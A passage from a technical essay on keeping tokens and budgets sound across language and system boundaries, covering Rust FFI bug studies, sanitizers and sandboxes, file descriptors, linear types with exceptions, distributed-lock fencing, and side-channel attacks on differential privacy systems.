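They started from all 125,804 packages, or *crates*, in Rust's public repository in September 2023. About 84,000 compiled without intervention, and 3,785 of those had both unit tests and foreign code in the required format. From these they obtained 9,130 tests, from 957 crates, that called a foreign function MiriLLI could execute. They found 46 bugs in 37 crates:

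| Kind of error | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 24 | C writes through a pointer that Rust lent for reading only |
| Typing | 12 | The Rust declaration leaves out the C function's return value |
| Allocation | 10 | Rust gives memory to C and never takes it back to free it |

Only 3 of the 46 required a change to the foreign code. For 34 the fix belonged in the Rust code around the call, and for 9 in the declaration. In most cases, then, the C library was doing what C allows, but the Rust programmer's code relied on different behavior. In six crates the declaration did not match the C function, and in all six it had been written by hand instead of generated with a tool.

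One bug was in `flate2`, a compression library that the Rust project maintains and that averaged more than 130,000 downloads a day. It follows the same pattern as the `stash` function in RichWasm's opening example. Rust creates a data stream and lends it to a C function, which sets it up and stores the pointer. Later, Rust creates a new exclusive reference to the stream and writes through it. Under Rust's rules, this invalidates the older pointer, but C then uses that pointer to read the stream. McCormack and colleagues fixed the bug by making both sides use a single raw pointer for every access.

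The 37 crates are about 4% of those tested, but this is a poor estimate of how common such bugs are. On average, 61% of the tests stopped at an operation that MiriLLI did not support and another 10% ran out of time, so the tests may have missed many bugs. However, nobody has identified any of the 46 bugs as a security vulnerability, and McCormack and colleagues did not determine whether the bugs changed how the programs behaved when run normally.

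Rust also has no settled rules for which pointer uses are allowed, only two proposed definitions. Of the 90 tests that violated the older definition in foreign code, 59 produced no violation under the newer one, though some of these stopped early at an unsupported operation. The 46 bugs include only pointer errors that violate both definitions.

### Checking where a raw pointer becomes a reference

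A *sanitizer* is a compiler feature that adds a check before each memory access and stops the program if the access is invalid. It works for both C and Rust, but the checks slow the program down, and in Rust most of them are redundant because the compiler has already established that the accesses are valid. *SafeFFI* (Braunsdorf, Lange and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the checks to the point where unchecked pointers enter checked code.

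Suppose a C function returns a raw pointer to a 16-byte structure, and Rust code converts it into a reference. SafeFFI checks once, at the conversion, that the memory is still allocated and at least 16 bytes long. Rust's rules cover every later access through that reference or through references to its fields, so the sanitizer can skip checking those accesses. It skips the most checks when the accesses are inside a loop.

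SafeFFI also checks references when the program loads them from memory, because foreign code may have overwritten them there. It checks references that a function returns, and rechecks a reference after any call that might have freed memory.

On a set of popular crates, SafeFFI left 22% of the original checks in place on average, but its effect on speed was smaller. Programs took 2.71 times as long with AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, as without it, and SafeFFI reduced this to 2.44. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from the sanitizer's bookkeeping, which SafeFFI doesn't remove and which alone makes programs take 2.10 times as long. With a different sanitizer on ARM processors, SafeFFI reduced the factor from 3.18 to 2.29.

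RustSan, a rival system, removes more of the run-time overhead of checking than SafeFFI does. But it has to analyse the whole program at once, and Braunsdorf and colleagues report that such approaches have a compile-time overhead of at least 5.91-fold, compared with 2.01-fold for SafeFFI.

SafeFFI caught every known vulnerability in the test set that the underlying sanitizer caught, and it reported 21 of them earlier, at the faulty conversion instead of at a later access. It can miss an error if another thread frees the memory between the check and the access. It also detects only memory errors. In the `flate2` bug, C's pointer points to allocated memory that is large enough, so SafeFFI would not report it.

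### Why isolation is not enough

A more drastic remedy is to run the foreign library in a sandbox, where it cannot access Rust's memory. *Building Bridges*, a 2025 paper by Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues on the Omniglot system, argues that the Rust program can still have undefined behaviour, because the library can return values that Rust's types do not allow.

In their example, a C encryption function returns a `bool` to report success. A Rust `bool` is always 0 or 1, but many C programs define the type as an ordinary integer, so the function might return 2. The Rust code stores the result in a type with two variants:

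```
enum Message {
    Encrypted(bool, &[u8]),
    Unencrypted(CString),
}
```

To save space, the compiler also records the variant in the byte that holds the `bool`. The values 0 and 1 mean `Encrypted`, and 2 means `Unencrypted`. When the program stores an encrypted message with a `bool` of 2, it reads back an unencrypted one. It then treats the address of the encrypted data as a string that it owns and may free, even though the library never left its sandbox.

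The same function causes a second problem if it encrypts data in place, because it then returns a pointer to the buffer it received. The program then has both a read-only reference and a writable reference to the same memory, which Rust forbids.

Omniglot combines the sandbox with checks on the values that come out of it. A pointer from the library starts as a bare address that safe Rust cannot dereference. The program first *upgrades* the pointer, which confirms that it points into the library's memory, and then *validates* the contents, which confirms, for instance, that a `bool` is 0 or 1. The program can read the value as an ordinary Rust value only after both steps.

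A later call to the library could change that memory, so validation has to expire. Omniglot enforces this with Rust's borrowing rules. Validating a value borrows a marker for reading, and calling the library or writing to its memory requires exclusive use of the same marker. The compiler therefore rejects a program that validates an array, calls the library and then prints the array. The marker adds no run-time overhead.

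Schuermann and colleagues measured the cost of the sandbox and the cost of their checks separately. The first three libraries ran on Tock, an operating system for small devices, and the others on Linux:

| Library | Task | Slowdown from the sandbox | Further slowdown from the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLib | Authenticate 4 kB of data | 0.44% | 0% |
| LittleFS | Write and read a file | 20.1% | 0.5% |
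| LwIP | Answer a network ping | 52.1% | 3.4% |
| Brotli | Compress and decompress 1 kB of text | 0.6% | 0% |
| libsodium | Hash 32 kB of data | 3.4% | 0% |
| libpng | Decode a small image | 12.7% | 0.8% |

The sandbox accounts for nearly all the overhead, which is highest when calls are short and frequent. The checks take little time, partly because any pattern of bits is a valid number, so the compiler can delete the check for arrays of bytes. Text takes longer because Omniglot must read all of it to check that its encoding is valid.

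These figures are far lower than SafeFFI's, but the two systems protect against different things. SafeFFI instruments the whole program, including unsafe blocks in the Rust code, and requires no code changes. Omniglot adds work only at calls to the library. It trusts any unsafe Rust that bypasses its restrictions, and programmers have to rewrite the code around each call. However, it covers invalid values and forbidden sharing, which SafeFFI does not check for. Neither system would detect the coin that `ptr::read` copied.

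Omniglot's protection also depends on the platform. On Tock, it can confine an actively malicious library. On Linux, such a library could make system calls that change the memory layout and escape the sandbox, so developers must either check that it makes no such calls or block them.

Validation can never recover some values from a foreign library, because their bytes do not show what they mean. Examples are a Rust reference and a token that records which step of a protocol comes next. Schuermann and colleagues recommend keeping such a value in Rust's memory and giving the library a symbol that refers to it. For a coin, the symbol could be a number. The library can copy the number any number of times, and Rust code can reject the second request to spend the coin, much as a run-time flag does.

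### A program that edits its own memory

Braunsdorf and colleagues list an intact operating system among their assumptions. But a program may not need a compromised operating system to get around Rust's rules. Linux offers each program a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, whose contents are the program's own memory. Safe Rust can open files and write to them, so it can also do this:

```
let address = &coin as *const Coin as u64;
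let mut memory = OpenOptions::new().write(true).open("/proc/self/mem")?;
memory.seek(SeekFrom::Start(address))?;
memory.write_all(&new_bytes)?;
```

The code contains no unsafe block, yet it overwrites a coin at a moment when Rust's rules forbid anyone to change it. Rust could mark as unsafe every function that opens files, but that would make the mark nearly useless.

According to the documentation of Rust's standard library, by contrast, the safety guarantee covers only what the program itself can do, not what outside entities can do to it. `/proc/self/mem` counts as an outside entity even when the program controls it, as do debuggers and physical attacks on the hardware. Ruling out this route requires a sandbox, which the standard library does not provide.

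In a program that holds coins or budgets, the absence of `unsafe` in a component is therefore not enough to show that the component cannot alter a balance. A plug-in written entirely in safe Rust can alter one if the operating system lets it open that file, so the permissions under which the program runs are part of the trusted base.

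## Handles that no longer match what they stand for: files, Java objects and leases

A token can become wrong even if nobody tampers with the program's memory. The thing it stands for may change, or the program may never reach the line that would have released it. A token and its external resource can come apart in four ways:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A token with no resource | A program keeps the number of a file it has already closed |
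| One resource with two tokens | Two parts of a program hold the same number, and each expects to close the file |
| A resource with no token | A Java object stays in memory because a Haskell program lost its only reference to it |
| A token and a resource whose states disagree | A program treats a lock as held after the lock service has given it to someone else |

In checked code, affine types rule out the first two mismatches, and linear types also rule out the third if the program runs to completion. Neither prevents the fourth, which starts with an event outside the program. Outside events can also cause the first mismatch, for example when a coin on one blockchain represents an asset on another and that asset disappears.

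### Files: a number that the system reuses

On Unix-like systems, a file handle is a *descriptor*, a small integer that the operating system looks up in a table of the program's open files. When a program closes a file, the number becomes free, and the next file the program opens gets the lowest free number. Suppose a program contains a logger and a database that both use descriptors directly, and the logger has a bug that makes it close its file twice:

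| Step | File behind number 7 |
|---|---|
| The logger opens `log.txt` and receives 7 | `log.txt` |
| The logger closes 7 but keeps the number | none |
| The database opens `accounts.db` and receives 7 | `accounts.db` |
| The logger closes 7 again | none |
| The logger opens `log2.txt` and receives 7 | `log2.txt` |
| The database writes a payment to 7 | `log2.txt` |

The payment ends up in the log, and the operating system reports success at every step. After the first close, the logger has a token with no resource. Once the database opens its file, that stale token refers to a resource again, so one file has two tokens.

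The types of Linear Haskell's file operations rule out the second close, but only if the integer stays hidden inside the handle. Rust's standard library hid it incompletely. Rust's *I/O safety*, a design document also known as RFC 3128, describes the loophole. The function `File::from_raw_fd`, which turns any integer into a file, was already `unsafe`. But many library functions accepted any value that could supply a descriptor, and a plain integer qualified:

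```
fn do_some_io<FD: AsRawFd>(input: &FD)    // accepts do_some_io(&7)
fn do_some_io<FD: AsFd>(input: &FD)       // rejects it
```

With the first signature, safe code could read or write a file that belonged to another part of the program. The second signature uses the proposal's replacement, which only types that own or borrow a descriptor provide. The two basic types are `OwnedFd`, whose destructor closes the descriptor, and `BorrowedFd`, which, like a reference, cannot outlive the owner. In the example above, the logger's first close would use up its `OwnedFd`, so the second close would not compile.

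The proposal had to justify using `unsafe` for this purpose, because Rust's developers had already decided to reserve the keyword for memory safety. One argument is that a misused descriptor can break memory safety too. Linux lets a program create an anonymous file and map it into memory, and a library could present that memory to safe code as bytes that nobody will change. Other code that guesses the descriptor could then overwrite or shorten the file. The second argument is that if code can reach resources that nobody gave it, a programmer can't work out what a component may do without reading every other component. This argument seems to me the more general one, since it applies to any token.

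The new types have the same representation as a bare integer, so a programmer can use them directly in declarations of C functions such as `read` and `close`. But they assume that a C function won't close a descriptor it borrows, and, as with any foreign call, nothing in the types prevents it from doing so. By contrast, according to the Rust proposal, Android detects improper closes with run-time checks, which work across languages.

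The operating system can also share a file in ways that Rust does not control, so another program may change the file while this one holds the only `OwnedFd`. For this reason, the proposal does not distinguish between read-only and exclusive access to a descriptor, unlike Rust's rules for memory. Leaking is also safe in Rust, so a program can forget an `OwnedFd` and leave the file open with no token.

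The proposal leaves open what it means for a resource's lifetime to belong to a handle that is only an integer. If two calls to `open` both return 7, the two handles look the same. The compiler can track which call a 7 came from inside Rust code, but the operating system receives only the number.

### Java objects that nobody deletes

A Haskell program can call Java code in the same process, but each language has its own garbage collector. When Haskell code receives a Java object, it gets a reference that keeps the object in Java's memory until Haskell code deletes the reference. The program may crash if it uses the reference after deleting it, and Java can never reclaim the object if the program doesn't delete the reference.

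*Making two garbage collectors be good neighbours (using linear types)* (Domínguez and Boespflug, 2017) first considers letting Haskell's garbage collector delete references to Java objects that the program can no longer reach. This mostly works, but the collector runs only when Haskell needs memory, so Java can run out while Haskell still has plenty.

They also tried scopes that delete all their references when they end. In a large server application, they began with one scope per client request, and later had to nest scopes to keep the number of references low. Eventually, several teams found it hard to be sure that the number stayed bounded on every code path.

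With linear types, the compiler can require the program to delete each reference exactly once. In a later version of the library, which Tweag, a software company, described on its blog, every call to Java deletes the references it receives. A program that needs an object for two calls must first duplicate the reference. The following program, in simplified notation, tries to read two numbers from an empty list:

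```
it1        <- iterator of an empty list
(it2, it3) <- newLocalRef it1
x0         <- next it2        -- throws an exception
x1         <- next it3        -- never runs
return (x0 + x1)
```

The compiler accepts the program because it uses each of the three references once. But the exception occurs before the call that would have deleted `it3`. If the program catches the exception further out and continues, the Java object still has a reference that no Haskell code can reach.

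The fix is to run the whole program inside a *local frame*, a scope that Java itself keeps track of. Java records each local reference that the program creates during the frame, and deletes any that remain when the frame ends. The Haskell function `withLocalFrame` ends the frame after an exception as well as after a normal return:

```
withLocalFrame : Linear.IO (Unrestricted a) → IO a
```

The result must be unrestricted, so the program can return a number but not a reference, which would be invalid outside the frame. In Domínguez and Boespflug's design, code inside the frame also cannot catch exceptions, so every exception reaches the function that cleans up. They consider this a minor restriction, since many applications catch exceptions in only a few places.

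This resembles the earlier method of lending a token for one call, except that checked code inside the frame must still delete each reference on the normal path, so the frame can be large without filling up with dead references. Domínguez and Boespflug point out that with affine types, a function could return without deleting anything, and the programmer would need many small scopes again.

### Whether an exception breaks linearity

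Borretti, who designed the linear language Austral, writes in *Linear Types and Exceptions* that exceptions remove the guarantee that a terminating program frees every resource. Spiwack (2020) argues in *On linear types and exceptions* that Linear Haskell never gave this guarantee unconditionally. In Linear Haskell, a function is linear if it consumes its argument exactly once *when its result is consumed exactly once*. After an exception, nothing consumes the result, so the condition fails and the function may leave its argument unconsumed.

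On this reading, linear types are a tool for building a resource library, and the library has to handle exceptions. Spiwack wrote one in which the function that runs a program tracks the program's resources and releases any that remain after an exception. Programmers who add foreign functions must also make sure that those functions are linear, including when an exception occurs.

Spiwack is right about the definition, but this doesn't contradict Borretti's practical point. The Java program's type is correct, but `it3` still leaks without a frame. Someone who relies on "exactly once" for an external resource therefore has to check what the library does after an error, because the type alone doesn't show it.

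Exceptions skip the rest of a computation, but some languages also let a program run it twice. A search program may save its position at a choice, try one option, and then go back to try the other. If the code after the choice closes a file, it closes the file twice, even though `close` appears only once in the source. In *Soundly Handling Linearity* (2023), Tang, Hillerström and colleagues therefore track how often the rest of a computation may run, as well as how often the code uses a value. They prove that their system neither discards nor duplicates a linear value.

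### Destructors as the default clean-up

In Rust and C++, a value's destructor also runs when an exception ends its scope. *Linear Effects, Exceptions, and Resource Safety* (Congard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Douence, 2025) shows how to derive this feature from linear logic.

When an exception interrupts a program, something has to happen to the variables that the rest of the program would have used. An ordinary affine language simply drops them. A strictly linear language has no operation that drops them, so code that might fail cannot hold any linear variables. Congard and colleagues add an operation that drops a value and may have an effect as it does so:

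```
dropping an ordinary affine value:      A → I
dropping a value with a destructor:     A → T I
```

Here `I` is the type of an empty result, and `T` marks a computation that may have effects, such as closing a file. A compiler can build destructors for larger values from those of their parts. For example, the program destroys a pair of files by closing the second and then the first.

Their model of the outside world is a list of free resources. The operation `new` takes the first resource from the list, or raises an exception if the list is empty, and `delete` puts a resource back at the front. Suppose there are two resources and the program asks for three:

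| Step | Program holds | Free list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | [r1, r2] |
| First `new` | r1 | [r2] |
| Second `new` | r1, r2 | [ ] |
| Third `new` raises an exception | r1, r2 | [ ] |
| Destructor of r2 | r1 | [r2] |
| Destructor of r1 | nothing | [r1, r2] |

Congard and colleagues prove that if a program finishes with a result that contains no resources, the final list holds exactly the resources of the original list, even after an error. If the program always releases the newest resource first, the order is the same too. A program can change the order of release with an explicit `move` operation. If it released r1 before r2 here, the final list would be [r2, r1].

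In this system a program can return a resource or store it in a list, which is difficult with functions that open a file for one call. The programmer also doesn't need to write separate clean-up code for every operation that can fail, as C programmers do. In a typical example from the slides for *Linear Effects, Exceptions, and Resource Safety* (2025), a C program has to jump to a line that closes the first file if a second one fails to open. C's types do not record whether a function that received the file has already closed it, so the programmer may close it twice.

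The theorem depends on `delete` always succeeding. Putting an item back on a list cannot fail, but closing a real file can, for example when the system only then detects that it could not save the last data to a network drive. *Resource Polymorphism* (Munch-Maccagnoni, 2018) explains that the underlying mathematics gives no meaning to an exception that escapes from a destructor. If exceptions could escape, a program already handling one error could have several at once. In practice, a destructor has to suppress the error or record it somewhere, and Rust's `File` ignores it. The program then no longer has a token for the file, but the data may not have been saved.

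A default can also be the wrong choice on the normal path. *Linear Types in Vale and Mojo* (Ovadia, 2024) gives the example of a C++ loop that starts ten threads, which should run in parallel. The programmer forgets to store the `jthread` objects in a list, so each one goes out of scope at the end of its iteration. Its destructor waits for the thread to finish before the loop continues, so the threads run one after another, although nothing leaks.

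With a linear thread type, the compiler would reject the loop until the programmer decided whether to wait for each thread, let it run independently or put it in the list. A linear token that represents a promise to pay would also force a decision, since neither paying nor cancelling is a safe default. Spiwack's library combines the two approaches. The compiler requires an explicit release on the normal path, and clean-up is automatic only after an exception. For resources that a program alone controls, this seems to me the best of the designs, provided that the clean-up action makes sense for the resource.

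### A lock that expires while its holder is paused

All the methods so far assume that a resource stays available until the program gives it up, but many services don't guarantee this. When several computers share a file, for instance, a lock service lets only one of them change it at a time. If a computer crashed while holding a permanent lock, no other computer could ever change the file. Lock services therefore usually grant a *lease*, a lock that expires after a fixed time.

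*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes what can go wrong with a lease. Suppose a file contains an account balance of 100, and a lease on the file lasts 10 seconds. Client 1 acquires the lease, reads the balance and prepares to deduct 20. Then its garbage collector pauses the program for 14 seconds. Meanwhile the lease expires, and client 2 acquires a new one, deducts 30 and writes 70. Client 1 resumes and writes 80, which overwrites client 2's deduction. The balance should be 50.

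Client 1's program may be linear. It received one lock token, never copied it, and used it once. The program executed no instructions during the pause, so no rule about its actions could have changed the token. The lock service recorded that the lease had expired, but the token in the client's memory still indicated that the client held the lock.

Checking the time before the write does not help. Client 1 could look at the clock after 9.9 seconds, find that it still has the lock, and then pause before writing. Kleppmann notes that garbage collectors have paused programs for several minutes, and that the HBase database used to have this bug. Programs without a garbage collector can pause too, for instance while waiting for a disk. Even if the client never pauses, its request may arrive late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

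Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing number*, which the lock service increases each time it grants the lock. The client sends its number with every request, and the storage service remembers the highest number it has received. It rejects any request with a lower one. With Kleppmann's numbers, 33 and 34, the example becomes:

| Time | Event | Highest number seen | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Client 1 acquires the lock with number 33 | 32 | 100 |
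| 1 s | Client 1 reads 100, sending 33, and then pauses | 33 | 100 |
| 10 s | The lease of client 1 expires | 33 | 100 |
| 12 s | Client 2 acquires the lock with number 34 | 33 | 100 |
| 13 s | Client 2 reads 100, sending 34 | 34 | 100 |
| 14 s | Client 2 writes 70, sending 34 | 34 | 70 |
| 15 s | Client 1 tries to write 80, sending 33 | 34 | 70 |

The storage service rejects the last request because 33 is lower than 34. Client 1 can then acquire the lock again with number 35, read 70 and write 50, which is correct.

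Kleppmann recommends sending the number with every access, including reads. Suppose the clients in the table sent it only with writes, and client 1 woke up at 13.5 seconds, after client 2 had read the balance but before it had written. The storage service would not yet have received a number above 33, so it would accept client 1's write of 80. Client 2 would then write 70, based on the old balance, and client 1's payment would be lost. If client 2 sends 34 with its read, the service has already received the newer lock's number when client 1 tries to write, so it rejects the write.

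The service does not enforce the expiry time. If client 1 woke up at 12.5 seconds, its write would succeed even though its lease had expired, because client 2 had not yet accessed the file. This is harmless, since client 2 would then read 80 and write 50. The fencing number prevents an old lock holder from interfering once a new one has started work, without relying on anyone's clock.

The storage service must compare the number and perform the write as one indivisible step, for the same reason that a wrapper must check and change its flag in one step. Every client must also take part, because a program that writes to the file without a number, or with an invented one, defeats the scheme. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, which describes the company's own lock with fencing, also states that all of a system's components must participate in the protocol.

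### What to do when the resource cannot check

Kleppmann was criticizing Redlock, a lock algorithm for the Redis database. Its designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, replied the next day under his online name, antirez (2016). He objected that people need locks most when they have no other control over the resource. If the storage service can already reject conflicting writes, he argued, a strong lock is probably unnecessary. Often the lock protects a call to another company's service, or even the movement of a physical object, where the resource can't compare fencing numbers.

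He also proposed an alternative for storage that supports conditional writes. Redlock gives each lock a large random value. A client stores this value next to the data when it starts work, and its later write succeeds only if the value is still there. In the example, client 2 would replace client 1's value with its own, so client 1's write of 80 would fail. But the random values have no order, so if client 1 had paused before storing its value, it could resume, replace client 2's value and make client 2's write fail instead, even though client 2 holds the lock. No payment would be lost, but client 2 would have to start again.

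The two also disagreed about whether Redlock could issue two valid locks at once. Redlock uses five servers, and a client must acquire the lock on three of them. Kleppmann described a case in which client 1 acquires the lock on servers A, B and C, the clock on C jumps forward so that the lease there expires early, and client 2 acquires the lock on C, D and E. One resource then has two tokens. The error is in minting, and the clients' types rely on correct minting without checking it. antirez replied that administrators can prevent such jumps, but agreed that Redis should switch to a clock that only moves forward.

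In Kleppmann's second case, client 1 pauses while the servers' replies are on their way to it. As antirez replied, Redlock handles this case because the client checks the time again after it receives the replies and discards a lock that has already expired. But he acknowledged that a delay after this check causes the original problem, and that every lock with automatic expiry has this problem.

In both proposed remedies, the storage service decides at the moment of the write whether the client's claim is still current. I think this is necessary for any resource that someone else can revoke, because the revocation can always come between the client's last check and the effect of its request. Only the party that carries out the request can put the revocation and the request in a definite order. A more precise type for the lock token would not change this, because the type describes what the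 client does with the token, and the client may do everything correctly.

If the resource cannot check requests itself, a designer can force them all through a trusted intermediary that does. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because a request the intermediary has already forwarded may still arrive late. A client that gets no reply may not know whether its request took effect. For a physical action, the system may have to wait longer than any plausible delay before giving the lock to another client, which again relies on an assumption about time.

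A check at the resource also needs a token that identifies a single grant. The operating system checks a descriptor each time a program uses it, but it accepted the logger's second close because 7 had become the number of another open file. Fencing numbers avoid this because the lock service never issues the same one twice. If the system gave every opened file a number it had never used before, the logger's second close would fail and the database's file would stay open.

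## Differential privacy: a typed budget and its side channels

A storage service can reject an outdated lock number because it tracks which lock is current. Some budgets represent things that no outside party can check or take back, such as information about people. Once a hospital has published a statistic about its patients, it cannot retrieve what readers have learned or measure how much that was. Differential privacy instead calculates a privacy loss for each answer from a database, and the database stops answering when the losses reach a fixed total.

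### How privacy losses add up

Suppose an analyst asks how many patients at a hospital are over 40. If the analyst already knows the age of everyone except John Doe, an exact answer reveals whether he is over 40. The hospital therefore adds random noise to the count before releasing it.

A randomized query q is *ε-differentially private* if the following holds for every set S of possible answers and any two databases b and b′ that differ in one person's record:

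```
Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q(b′) ∈ S]
```

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Reed and Pierce, in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010), give the example of a patient who fears losing his health insurance because of a published statistic. If the chance of losing it is 5% without his record and ε is 0.1, the chance with his record is at most about 5.5%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

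Suppose the hospital then answers a second query with ε = 0.2. The factors multiply, so the exponents add:

```
e^0.1 · e^0.2 = e^0.3 ≈ 1.35
```

The patient's chance of losing his insurance is now at most 6.7%, and the two queries have used 0.3 of the budget. The sum is valid even if the analyst chooses the second query after seeing the first answer.

Without a privacy budget, an analyst could repeat one query many times and average the noise away. The budget applies to the whole database, since several analysts might pool their answers. Once it is used up, the database must never answer another query. Reed and Pierce write that this idea of data being used up first led them to base their language on linear logic.

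### Types that measure sensitivity

How much noise a query needs depends on its *sensitivity*. A function is c-sensitive if it multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so a count has sensitivity 1. The usual method adds Laplace noise, which becomes exponentially less likely with distance from zero:

```
density at x = (1/2k) · e^(−|x|/k)        where k = c/ε
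```

If one record changes the true answer by c, this curve shifts by c, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(c/k) = e^ε. For a count with ε = 0.1, k is 10, so the published number is off by 10 patients on average.

Working out the sensitivity of each new query by hand takes an expert. In Reed and Pierce's language, Fuzz, the type checker does it. The types are graded, but a variable's grade limits how sensitive the program may be to that variable, not how often the program may use it. The arithmetic is almost the same as for counting uses. In the pair (x, x), both halves vary with x, so the pair varies twice as much as x does, and x's grade is 1 + 1 = 2. The system is affine because a program may ignore a variable.

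The count of patients over 40 looks like this:

```
over_40   : row → bool
filter    : (row → bool) → db ⊸ db
size      : db ⊸ ℝ
add_noise : ℝ ⊸ ○ℝ

count b = add_noise (size (filter over_40 b))
count   : db ⊸ ○ℝ
```

In Fuzz, ⊸ marks a function with sensitivity 1, and → marks one with no restriction. The type `○ℝ` describes a random computation that yields a number. Reed and Pierce define the distance between two random computations so that a 1-sensitive function from databases to `○ℝ` is exactly an ε-differentially private query, for an ε chosen beforehand. A query with the type `!n db ⊸ ○ℝ`, where `!n` permits sensitivity n, uses at most nε of the privacy budget. The program may use the released answer without restriction, because further calculation with it reveals nothing more about the people in the database.

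The types also show when two queries together use no more of the privacy budget than one. The operation `split` divides a database into the records that meet a condition and those that don't. Each record ends up in only one part, so noisy counts of both parts use a total of ε, not 2ε.

One round of k-means clustering, a method for finding groups of nearby points, uses more of the privacy budget. For each group it needs noisy totals of the x-coordinates and the y-coordinates, and a noisy count. It therefore uses the data three times, and its type gives a privacy loss of 3ε. Two rounds use 6ε. Reed and Pierce ran the program on 12,500 artificial points with 6ε set to 0.05, and it usually came reasonably close to the true centres.

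This guarantee covers the answer, but Reed and Pierce noticed that a program can also leak information by failing to return one. A filter condition might loop forever on one record, so the query finishes only if that record is absent. They suggested limiting the number of steps per record. If the code exceeds the limit, a filter leaves the record out, while an operation that transforms each record uses a default result.

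### What an analyst sees besides the answer

*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) examines such leaks in two systems that accept queries from strangers. PINQ adds private queries to C#, and Airavat adds them to a Java system for processing large datasets. Besides receiving an answer, a remote analyst can time it and can learn whether the system refused the query for lack of budget.

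The simplest attack uses time:

```
noisy sum, over every record r, of:
    if r shows that John Doe is ill, pause for 1 second
    return 0
```

The answer is always 0 plus noise, so it reveals nothing. But the query takes a second longer if John Doe is ill.

The second attack uses a variable that persists from one record to the next. The query returns 0 for each record until it reaches the target record, then returns 1 for that record and every later one. If a database has 10,000 records and the target is number 2,000, the sum is 8,001, but it would be 0 if the target were absent. The system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1.

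In the third attack, the query runs another query inside itself if it finds the record. The analyst then checks how far the budget has fallen. The balance is accurate in this case, so it reveals whether the record is in the data.

All three attacks worked on PINQ, whose download page carried a warning that nobody had secured the code. Airavat deducts from the privacy budget before a query runs, so the third attack fails. It also stops any query that tries to change a shared variable, but it then reports that the query was not differentially private. An attacker can write a query that attempts the change only if it finds John Doe's record, so the report reveals whether the record is there. Airavat's designers knew about the timing attack and argued that it leaks information very slowly. This is a weak defence, because a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a patient.

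Of these, only the timing attack also works on well-typed Fuzz queries. Fuzz has no shared variables, and a query's type determines, before the query runs, how much of the privacy budget it will use, which rules out the other two. But the type does not limit how long the code spends on a record, so the timing attack needed a separate solution.

### Fixing the cost and the time in advance

Haeberlen and colleagues implemented such a solution in a working version of Fuzz. Without reading the data, the type checker works out how much of the privacy budget a query would use, and the system refuses the query if too little remains. The refusal therefore cannot depend on a patient's record in the way the third attack requires.

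The system then runs the query's code on each record separately and gives it a fixed period T:

```
time per record   = T
result per record = f(record)    if f finishes within T
                    default      otherwise
```

If the code finishes a record early, the system waits. With only an upper limit, a malicious query could still take two milliseconds on every record except John Doe's and finish that one immediately. If the code runs too long, the system stops work on that record and uses the default the analyst supplied with the query. Stopping the whole query would reveal that some record had exceeded the limit.

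The default adds no leak through the answer. It must be a value the code could have returned anyway, and John Doe's record affects only his own contribution to the sum. The noise already hides any change of that size.

Memory needs similar treatment. The system stores every record in the same amount of space and turns off garbage collection while processing a record. After a `split`, it pads both parts with dummy rows to the length of the original database. Without this padding, the time taken by a later operation on the patients over 40 would increase with the number of such patients.

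An honest analyst loses no accuracy if T is long enough. In their tests, Haeberlen and colleagues set T 10% above the longest time any record took in sample data, and no honest query reached the limit. With 10,000 records, queries took between 2.5 and 6.8 times as long as on the unmodified system, mostly because of waiting and padding. The slowest, a k-means query, took 12.7 seconds. It divided the data into three groups, and the system padded each group to 10,000 rows, so it processed 30,000 rows instead of 10,000.

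They then ran five malicious Fuzz queries 100 times each, on the unmodified system and on the protected one, with and without the target's record in the database. These are the median times for four of them:

| What the query does when it finds the target | Unprotected, target present | Unprotected, target absent | Protected, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a lot of memory | 1.961 s | 0.317 s | 1.101 s |
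| Pauses | 1.621 s | 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Finishes early | 26.378 s | 26.384 s | 1.101 s |
| Pauses if the target's income is high | 2.168 s | 0.897 s | 2.404 s |

On the protected system, the two cases differed by less than a microsecond, compared with the roughly three microseconds the computer took to handle a routine timer interrupt. The protection assumes that the number of records is public, that the computer runs nothing else and that the attacker can measure time only over a network.

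Even under these assumptions, researchers later found a timing leak in Fuzz. Processors can take longer to calculate with *subnormal* numbers, which are extremely close to zero. A malicious query can return such a number for the target's record and still finish within T, but then delay the system when it adds up the results. Haeberlen and colleagues had given the sum no fixed period because they treated its running time as trivially predictable.

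Ordinary databases give attackers more opportunities because they optimize queries as they run them. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* demonstrates attacks on CHORUS, an open-source differentially private system from Uber. The attackers reconstructed millions of values perfectly, without prior knowledge and with a budget below ε = 1.0. The paper's defence rewrites each query so that the database either cannot use the revealing optimizations or cannot leak information through them.

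### Noise on a real machine

The proof that Laplace noise protects privacy assumes real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, of which there are only finitely many, and this can invalidate the proof even without a timing attack.

Imagine a crude noise generator that can produce only four values, each with probability 1/4:

```
noise:                 −1.3    −0.4     0.2     0.9
answers if count = 10:  8.7     9.6    10.2    10.9
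answers if count = 11:  9.7    10.6    11.2    11.9
```

An answer of 10.2 proves that the count is 10. This answer has probability 1/4 with one database and 0 with the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Real random number generators produce far more values, but the textbook method for Laplace noise still leaves gaps between the possible noise values, and the true answer affects which results are possible.

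In 2011, Ilya Mironov used these gaps to break the privacy of the Laplace mechanism with only a few queries. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable. He also proposed a remedy, with a proof that relies on mild assumptions about floating-point arithmetic. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues extended the attack to Gaussian noise in *Are We There Yet?* (2021) and used it successfully against deep-learning models trained with differential privacy.

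In Fuzz, this kind of error would be in the primitive `add_noise`. That primitive's type is correct for the mathematical function but not for a program that only approximates it, so queries would still type-check, but with a stated privacy loss that is too low.

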